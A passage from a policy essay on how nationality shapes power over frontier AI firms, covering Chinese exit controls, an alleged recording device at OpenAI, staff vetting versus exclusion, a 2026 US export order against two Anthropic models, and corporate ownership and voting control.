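The approval requirement weakens a DeepSeek researcher's threat to leave. She can still resign and join Alibaba, but she needs official approval to join Google in California. Her employer has less reason to fear losing her to a foreign rival, and the state can keep her knowledge in the country. This is the best evidence so far that governments can reduce researchers' power by law. It is less clear that she needs approval because of her citizenship, since the requirement seems to depend on a person's work, and a foreign engineer in the same post might need approval too.

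A Chinese citizen at an American laboratory cannot be sure that the Chinese authorities will let her leave again if she flies home to see her parents. Helping an American company train a model is not obviously an illegal act that harms China's interests, but Chinese officials would decide whether it was. She might therefore cancel the trip or become more receptive to a request for information.

Becoming a US citizen would help her somewhat. China does not recognise dual nationality, so its exit rules for Chinese citizens would no longer apply to her. But she would still not be safe. BNN Bloomberg reports that Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, a US citizen and an expert on Myanmar, in June over accusations of endangering national security. Her new citizenship also would not protect her parents, who would still be living in China. Citizenship matters to the coercion channel, but it is only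 one of several things that make a person vulnerable.

### The arrest at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. According to the complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September in the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, who had no authority to attend meetings there, had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier.

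Prosecutors also allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) cites a detention memo for these details and reports that his lawyers declined to comment. OpenAI, which dismissed him, said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

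None of this is a finding that he spied for Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge granted him $1 million bail on 24 November and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The prosecution had not shown that he was working for the Saudi government. On 3 December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that prosecutors had asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee.

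Even if every allegation is true, it is hard to say which channel the arrest illustrates. The messages describe a job offer and an appeal to national feeling, which would suggest allegiance, or simply ambition. No one is alleged to have threatened him. A single case, proved or not, is also not enough to show how Saudi engineers compare with others, though people have cited the arrest as evidence that foreign staff are dangerous.

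An older case suggests that citizenship is not a reliable guide to which employees might act for a foreign government. In 2019 US prosecutors charged Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, with acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. The complaint also alleged that Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at the company, had accessed confidential user data. Abouammo was a US citizen, as Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) notes, so a rule against foreign staff would have kept out Alzabarah but not him.

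### Excluding nationalities or vetting individuals

Casiano (2026) reported in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* that, after the arrest at OpenAI, advocacy groups warned that foreign nationals at AI companies endanger national security because the federal government does too little to oversee them. According to Khawam and Schnabel, administration officials had already floated going further by barring foreign employees from frontier models at American laboratories, until the industry objected.

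A defender of exclusion could argue as follows:

1. Some governments can put pressure on their citizens abroad, through exit bans and through relatives at home.
2. An employer cannot reliably find out which employees are under such pressure.
3. One employee who copies a frontier model's weights can do damage that no one can reverse.

Therefore, firms should keep citizens of those countries away from the weights.

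The second premise is the most important, because the case for exclusion fails if firms can identify the employees who pose a risk. Some evidence supports it. California's law on background checks gives employees the right to request copies of certain reports about them. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent firms from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to give an employee a counterintelligence assessment of that employee.

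Khawam and Schnabel would instead vet people according to the harm their access could do. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search for their names on government lists. Anyone who works with unreleased models, or tests models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and financial ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would undergo a deeper investigation, then continuous checks.

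They point out that other industries already handle the deemed export rule this way, and that even under US arms-export regulations, nationality alone does not bar a person from access. They also think exclusion would harm the United States, because China is recruiting the same people.

Suppose a firm has 2,000 technical staff, 500 of them foreign, and that two of the foreigners and one American are spies. Excluding all foreigners removes two spies and 498 honest people but leaves the American spy. If the firm instead vets everyone, catching two in three spies and wrongly barring 2% of honest staff, it also removes two spies but loses only about 40 honest people. Vetting is far better on these numbers. But if it catches only one spy in ten, the firm will probably miss all three, and exclusion starts to look attractive to anyone who cares mostly about protecting the weights.

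Nobody has published the real rates, and undetected spies don't appear in any statistics. The events at OpenAI can be used to argue for either exclusion or vetting. Supporters of exclusion can point out that the company hired Alfozan in July 2025 despite whatever checks it ran. But according to the prosecution, staff found the recorder within about two days, and OpenAI has found no sign that he took any weights, which supporters of vetting can cite in reply.

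Exclusion also works only on people who show their real passports. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share filing, people using false identities have applied for jobs there and the company expects more of them. Anthropic also warns in the filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join, which a check of nationality or contacts at hiring would miss. This is a good reason for continuous monitoring, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that involve watching its own staff.

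Researchers' past willingness to stay is poor evidence of what they would do if they could no longer do the work they came for. Defenders of exclusion can fairly point out that 87 of 100 researchers stayed through six years of visa delays and suspicion, so perhaps they would also accept a rule that keeps them away from a few sensitive files. But those 87 could still do that work when they chose to stay, and their choice is no evidence about students in Beijing who have yet to decide where to go.

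The two sides are closer than they seem on Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that existing licence exceptions do not cover them, and that US policy is to refuse them licences for arms-related technical data. They conclude that laboratories may have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests, whatever an individual's record. A moderate defender of exclusion, who wants to protect the weights without losing much of the staff, would also deny them access to the weights. The two sides still disagree about whether Chinese researchers should start with access to everything else or have to earn it.

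Vetting would also give officials more say over staffing at AI companies. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers the companies government help with checking their personnel. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. A foreign researcher might then lose her place on a project because of evidence that neither she nor her employer had seen. She would also have no vote to remove the officials who made the recommendation.

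## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

For two weeks in June 2026, many foreign researchers at Anthropic needed a US government licence to use their employer's newest models. The government excluded foreign staff and customers instead of vetting them. This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

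### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version, and Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

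At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to obtain a licence for any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

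The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign national employees. That night the company disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. It complied with the order, though it did not think the order met that standard.

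Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, to the organisations on an attached list, or to those organisations' foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved.

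The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. An Anthropic engineer on a work visa could now use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to use Fable 5. The difference is easy to explain for customers, because Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. It is less clear why the rules for staff should differ between the two models.

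On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

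Anthropic's own list of promises is more specific. It offered government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and said its staff would work beside them. It also offered a significant share of computing power for government research, and it trained a new filter to block the technique that Amazon had reported. Some of this continued earlier work with the government, so the order did not produce all of it. But after 30 June, Anthropic could lose its foreign market if it broke a promise.

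### The deemed export rule, step by step

The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter is the basis in statute for the deemed export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States can count as exporting it. To apply the rule, an American employer who wants to show some technology to a colleague has to work through several questions:

1. Is the technology subject to export controls? Published research, for example, is not.
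2. Would the employer be releasing technology or source code? Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count for this purpose.
3. Is the colleague a foreign person?
4. If so, which country does the colleague count as belonging to, and would sending the technology there require a licence?

The employer needs a licence only if the last answer is also yes and no exception applies. The *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) add that the rules do not regulate hiring. A firm may employ a foreign person who has permission to work, but it may need a licence before she can see certain things.

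The term "foreign person" covers individuals who are not US citizens, green card holders, or people with protected refugee or asylum status. It also covers foreign governments and, broadly, foreign companies.

Permanent residence can therefore matter more than citizenship. The rule does not apply to green card holders, and for others, permanent residence in a third country can count instead of citizenship. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Releasing technology to her in the United States counts as an export to the United Kingdom.

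The table compares how Lutnick's June letter treated five people in the United States with how the ordinary rule would treat them if a technology needed a licence for China but not for Britain.

| Person in the United States | Licence needed under the ordinary rule? | Licence needed under the June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | No |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | No |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain | No | Yes |
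| British citizen on a US work visa | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | Yes | Yes |

The letter required a licence for every country, which made the fourth question irrelevant. British citizens faced the same restriction as Chinese citizens, but a Chinese citizen with a green card could use the models as freely as an American.

Descriptions of the order often missed its apparent exemption for green card holders. Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote of the company's "non-citizen employees". Both phrases ordinarily include green card holders. But Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reads that term as defined in the export regulations, which exclude green card holders from it. On that reading, the order did not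 apply to them.

The descriptions also tended to leave out geography. Lutnick required a licence for any destination worldwide as well as for any foreign person. If using a model remotely counts as sending it abroad, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve even an American living in Paris, and US citizens would have been exempt only while in the United States.

### The legal grounds and the lawsuit

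Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

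BIS gives this notice in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown calls the use of these powers on Anthropic novel for several reasons. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute also defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not say which item the models were necessary for.

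A further problem was that customers use the models remotely. They type a prompt and get an answer, but never see the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

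The order's reach was also new. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on such concern.

The government might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to working back from object code to source code. A skilled programmer can sometimes do that, but the regulations still do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow and difficult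 extraction does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it should not make access to a model a release of the model.

The analogy depends on distillation being slow and difficult too. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by querying them systematically. The easier this becomes, the stronger the government's argument is. But that argument would support blocking customers who send millions of queries, and most foreign customers don't.

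Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority at least plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology, for example if they contain information necessary for tools used in cyberattacks. This would avoid the difficulty about release, because a user receives the answers. But Lutnick restricted the entire models. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify this, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough to stop the dangerous answers.

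The government had a much stronger legal case for barring some of Anthropic's foreign employees than for barring its foreign customers. Model weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, and an engineer who works with them directly has access to the technology itself. Yet the government exempted foreign staff after two weeks and kept the foreign public barred for longer.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences (S&P Global, 2026), but that does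 not explain why there was no public notice.

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. The company argued in its complaint that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the law on international economic emergencies allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

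Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could still try the same legal theory on another firm, and a short order may again end before a judge rules.

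### What nationality decided

In June 2026, a state used nationality to override a frontier AI firm. Three days after the firm released a model to anyone who wanted it, a licence requirement that depended on legal status had taken the model off the market. This contradicts the premise of the sceptic's argument that passports don't matter, which was that states cannot or will not override the firms, leaving them answerable only to their managers and customers.

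It is less clear that being American helped anyone. On 13 June, a customer in Ohio could not use Fable 5 whether she was American or Brazilian, so changing her nationality alone would have made no difference. But a test on one person misses the effect of customers' nationalities as a group. If all of Anthropic's customers had been Americans living in the United States, the company would have had no reason to disable the model.

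The mix of customers also gave the government more power than export law formally grants. Neither of the grounds that Lutnick cited lets Commerce stop an American company from serving Americans in the United States. But Anthropic could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones, so the government could cut off everyone's access by barring foreigners.

Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had such checks when the next order came, it could keep serving Americans and green card holders in the United States and cut off everyone else. US citizenship would matter much more to a customer than it did in June. The government might also find such an order easier to issue, because fewer voters would notice it.

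After 26 June, access to Mythos 5 depended more on a person's employer than on her citizenship. A Brazilian at an approved company could use the model if her employer gave her access. An American at a company not on the approved list could not. Export law had never required a licence for her to use it at home, but Anthropic did not offer it to the general public. In this case the sceptic was right that people get access through a job or a contract, and citizenship does not give them either one.

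### State power, foreign talent or a political grudge

Commentators disagreed about what the order revealed. Some facts suggest that the state can overrule the firms. Anthropic refused when officials asked it to hold back the models, but it disabled them the same night Lutnick ordered it to get a licence. In July, Kessler told Congress that other companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

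The government could keep Fable 5 from foreigners until Anthropic satisfied its concerns, though it could not design a safeguard or train a model. This veto power gave it influence over how Anthropic will test and release later models.

The government also had a reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. It settled after eighteen days, and both models became available again to their previous users. The order shows that the government can stop a release for a few weeks, but it is still unknown whether it could keep a popular model off the market for a year, over the firm's objections and in the face of a lawsuit.

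On a second reading, the firms' need for foreign talent limits what the government can do. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that a ban on foreign nationals denies most of the laboratories' engineers access to their own best models. They rely on the unconfirmed 70% figure for foreign-born staff, which would include green card holders and naturalised citizens, whom the ban did not cover.

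Rozenshtein makes a more modest version of the point, that such a ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. This may be why Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff before foreign customers in general. A simpler explanation is that an employer already holds its employees' immigration papers and can monitor their work, which makes them far easier to exempt than hundreds of millions of customers. Lutnick's stated reason was that Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. He also exempted the foreign staff of approved organisations, most of whom presumably had no part in building the model.

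If foreign researchers had real bargaining power, one would expect signs such as resignations or threats to resign. Kahn reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China, but eighteen days was too short to test that prediction.

The third reading is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called the government's record justifying its earlier measures against the company, including the supply chain label, "slim". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to similarly restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could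 identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report.

However, the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies it with computing power and stood to lose from a campaign to ruin it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the administration blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the order a reluctant last resort after the company refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration and become a critic of it, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

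The most useful comparison is with OpenAI, which the government asked two weeks later to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Officials were therefore not worried about Anthropic alone. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic had turned down a request before it received an order with threats of prosecution. Anthropic's harsher treatment looks like favouritism towards OpenAI, but it may reflect that refusal. Determining whether the administration held a grudge would require knowing what it would have done if OpenAI had also refused.

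## The nationality of owners and of the firm itself

The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic in one evening partly because Anthropic is an American company, with its offices, staff and money within reach of American courts. Its share filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its main office. But some of its investment comes from Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf. Whether that makes the company less American depends on how the law assigns nationality to companies and on what the investors' shares allow them to do.

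### How law gives a company a nationality

Legal systems use three main tests of a company's nationality: where it was incorporated, where it has its headquarters, and who controls it. The same company can have different nationalities under different tests.

The leading case on incorporation concerns Barcelona Traction, an electricity company incorporated in Canada that operated in Spain and had Belgian shareholders. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and it lost its property. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian investors who, it said, held 88% of the shares. The International Court of Justice (1970) held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. Under the general rule, only a company's own state can bring a claim when another state wrongs the company. Traditionally that is the state where the company is incorporated and has its registered office, here Canada.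 Canada had protested to Spain for some years and then stopped, which the court considered it free to do.

The judges acknowledged that some states protect a company only if its management or many of its shareholders are also from that state, but found that such a test was not generally accepted. The court had been stricter about people in the *Nottebohm* case of 1955, when it refused to let Liechtenstein bring a claim against Guatemala for a man who had become a Liechtenstein citizen but had spent most of his adult life in Guatemala.

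The Barcelona Traction rule determines which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, but states may consider who controls the company for other purposes. In the same judgment, the court noted that governments in both world wars disregarded the place of incorporation when dealing with companies with enemy owners, including companies formed under the governments' own law.

The American law that forced the sale of TikTok, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024, uses a similar idea in peacetime. It covers a company if the company has its headquarters in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if people or companies from those countries own at least 20% of it or direct it. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and it said in litigation over the law that global institutional investors owned about 58% of it. Neither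 point exempted it, because the law also names ByteDance and TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

A year later, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the limit, and MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, took 15%. The law therefore treated Chinese ownership as a danger but allowed Emirati ownership, so calling it a restriction on "foreign" ownership is too broad.

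### Reich and Tyson on whether ownership matters

Economists argued about the nationality of firms long before frontier AI existed. Robert Reich, later US labor secretary, opened the best-known dispute with *Who Is Us?*, an article in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1990. He compared two companies. Corporation A has American owners and an American headquarters but does most of its complex work abroad, with mostly foreign employees. Corporation B has foreign owners and a foreign headquarters but does much of its research and manufacturing in the United States. Reich thought that Corporation B mattered more to Americans, for roughly these reasons:

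1. Americans' living standards depend on what American workers can add to the world economy.
2. A firm increases what workers can add in the places where it employs people, trains them and does research, whoever owns it.
3. Large firms put that work wherever it pays best and have no special tie to their owners' country.

Therefore, American policy should favour firms that do skilled work in the United States over firms that Americans happen to own.

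Laura Tyson, who later became President Clinton's chief economic adviser, replied in *They Are Not Us* (The American Prospect, 1991). She shared Reich's aim of attracting skilled work but thought premise 3 was premature. In 1988 American multinationals still had 78% of their assets and 74% of their employees in the United States. American companies did only 8.6% of their research and development abroad, and few of the largest had a foreigner on the board.

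Tyson also qualified premise 2. A foreign-owned factory may employ as many Americans as a domestic one, but its parent company may gradually drive out American rivals and then control supply. Her example was memory chips. Six Japanese companies dominated that market and, she argued, had used a shortage to control supplies to foreign computer makers. She also thought foreign firms would never be quite the same as American ones for military purposes.

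In a rejoinder in The American Prospect (1991), Reich called her figures tautological, because a firm counts as an American multinational only if most of its activity is in the United States. This is a poor reply, since his own Corporation A is an American company with most of its employees abroad. He answered her worries about monopoly and defence better, by arguing that a government can enforce competition law against firms and require defence suppliers to keep critical research in the country, whoever owns them.

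When the magazine asked Reich and Tyson fourteen years later, both claimed to have been right. Tyson (2005) reported that American multinationals had 74% of their employees at home in both 1988 and 2001. Reich said that 48% of American imports came from American companies' own operations abroad. The two figures are compatible, because a company can keep most of its staff at home and still import a great deal from its foreign plants. A later article in The American Prospect (2023) argued that Reich was partly right but that there was still a "residual case" for domestic ownership.

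### DeepMind, British by location and American by ownership

Reich and Tyson were arguing about prosperity. DeepMind is close to Corporation B from Britain's point of view, because it has an American owner but does much of its research in London. It should count as one of Britain's own by Reich's standard, since it trains researchers there and pays them well. It is an exception to Tyson's observation that companies mostly make products abroad and keep innovation at home.

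Reich can be right about the jobs even if the owner holds the power. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, which ended the talks without granting it. The lab was in London and many of the people who wanted the change were British citizens, but this did not give them the authority to make it.

Reich's answer about equal rules also works less well here. Britain can apply the same competition law to DeepMind as to a British-owned laboratory, but no British rule stops the US government from giving orders to DeepMind's parent company. This is the strongest reason to side with Tyson on frontier AI.

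Britain still has some power over DeepMind. Its laws apply to work done in London, and if Google mistreated the staff, they could join a British rival without moving. Since January 2022, British ministers have also been able to review and block foreign purchases of AI companies, but Google had bought DeepMind eight years earlier. The jobs stayed in Britain after the sale, though Britain had no say in appointing the managers.

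### Shares and votes

An American parent company that owns all of a laboratory controls it. Most investors in frontier firms own far less, and the size of a stake does not reliably show how much power it gives them.

In a company that decides questions by simple majority, a founder might hold 50.1% of the votes, a Gulf fund 14%, and a third investor the other 35.9%. The fund's vote would never change a result, because the founder can win alone and the fund and the third investor together have only 49.9%.

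The Banzhaf index measures this by counting the cases in which a group of holders with a majority of votes would lose that majority if one member left. A holder's index is the share of those cases in which she is that member. In this company the founder's index is 1 and the fund's is 0, the same as if the fund had no votes.

The result is very different if holders A, B and C have 40%, 30% and 30%.

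| Group with a majority | Combined votes | Members who could end the majority by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | A, B |
| A and C | 70% | A, C |
| B and C | 60% | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100% | none |

Each holder appears twice among the six entries in the last column, so each has an index of one third. A's extra shares bring more profit but no more voting power. In a company split 49%, 49% and 2%, the holder with 2% has as much voting power as each of the others.

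The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but among real shareholders some combinations may be more likely than others. If one foreign government owns both B and C and makes them vote together, they have 60% and A has no power. Two private investors who merely share a nationality have no such reason to vote together. Nationality affects voting power only if it makes shareholders vote as a bloc, and a common owner does that much more reliably than common citizenship.

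### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing sets out a structure close to the example with the dominant founder. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, four of which matter most for control.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% in total |
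| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |

The Class F share carries no right to profits, and new share issues cannot dilute it. The seven founders together own much less than 50.1% of the company. Lichtenberg says each holds about 240 million Class A shares and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not affect their control of the Class F share.

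Helping to found Anthropic isn't enough to gain a share of control over it. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder, although he is not in the group that holds the vote.

If each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, four of them can decide. One founder's vote then decides the outcome whenever the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six could vote. An outside holder of Class A shares cannot decide the outcome, whatever her nationality. If a founder left, however, the remaining six could tie. When no majority of founders agrees, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so the Class A holders would decide the outcome.

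The trust limits the founders' control of Anthropic by electing most of the directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

The founders' control ends when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, regardless of their citizenship. Citizenship may matter a little more for the trust. Of its four current members, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group that advises the government on national security, and Richard Fontaine advised a US senator. A foreigner would be very unlikely to have had Bernanke's career. But the trust presumably wanted experience of this kind, which many Americans lack, rather than citizenship itself.

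### American and foreign investors without control

*Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the expected stakes of Anthropic's two largest partners after the share sale. Both are American, and together they would own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no ordinary vote. Amazon's projected stake is hard to reconcile with the 12% cap reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), unless shares are counted differently for the cap.

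They have influence by other means. In April Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, but $30 billion of that depends on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also needs its partners' computers. A funding announcement from May 2026, which Singapore's sovereign fund GIC also published, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. A partner that can delay money or chips can press its views without a shareholder vote.

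Foreign investors tend to have less of both. GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The round valued the company at $380 billion, so all the participants together bought a little under 8%. MGX and Qatar's sovereign fund have also invested in Anthropic. The newsletter Augment Pulse also lists the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix as investors. They supply memory chips, so they may matter more as suppliers than as owners.

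SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, probably has the largest foreign stake in an American frontier firm. It owned about 11% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, and said in February 2026 that investing a further $30 billion would raise its stake to about 13%. But OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board, so SoftBank cannot choose directors by voting its shares.

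SoftBank did have influence over the restructuring itself. In 2025 it reserved the right to cut a $40 billion investment in half if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year. Investors in an earlier round, most of them American, had attached a similar condition, so SoftBank would presumably have asked for the same thing if it had been American rather than Japanese.

Gulf funds are harder to assess this way because governments own them and may want something besides a profit. In a 2025 memo to staff that *Wired* obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that investors from the region could gain soft power through the implicit promise of money in future funding rounds. He thought the company should take their money but refuse any conditions. A private American fund can make the same implicit promise, but nobody expects it to ask for data centres in its home country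 or help with that country's foreign policy.

### Governments and firms that check the owner

Foreign investors are in a weak position partly because of American law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers, and the president can block those that threaten national security. Tyson cited this power, then three years old, as evidence that the law already distinguished between "them and us".

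A 2018 law extended the committee's reviews to smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the stake gives a foreigner a board seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. A foreign fund can avoid much of this by taking shares without those rights. An American fund with the same 14% could ask for a board seat without facing such a review. In this respect, an investor's nationality affects what power it can buy. The reviews would also limit proposals to spread shares in frontier firms more widely across the world, since foreigners who held shares without votes would receive profits but have no say in decisions.

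Companies sometimes restrict foreign ownership more than the law requires. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to CNBC. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The shares it bought carried no votes, so Anthropic was evidently concerned about more than voting power.

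In September 2025 Anthropic began to apply an ownership rule to its customers too. It already refused to serve customers in China. It now also refuses companies elsewhere if their ownership puts them under the control of a country it does not serve. This includes any company that is more than half owned by firms headquartered in such countries. For example, if Chinese companies own 55% of a software firm in Singapore, the firm cannot use Claude, even if all its engineers are Singaporean or American. It could use Claude if the Chinese companies owned 45% and had no other means of control.

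Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force companies to share data and assist intelligence agencies, whatever the people who run them would prefer. This concern about coercion rather than loyalty explains why the rule is based on where companies are headquartered instead of their owners' citizenship. The 50% threshold does not obviously cover a Chinese citizen in Singapore who owns her company outright, though she may have parents in Shanghai whom officials could threaten.

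No government ordered Anthropic to adopt this rule. The rule is a real case of what the Norwegian company Halden did in the earlier example, except that it applies to customers rather than staff. The sceptic's argument depends on the premise that nationality makes no difference to who gets office, shares or contracts. That premise is false for contracts with Anthropic if "nationality" includes the nationality of a customer's owners.

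### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

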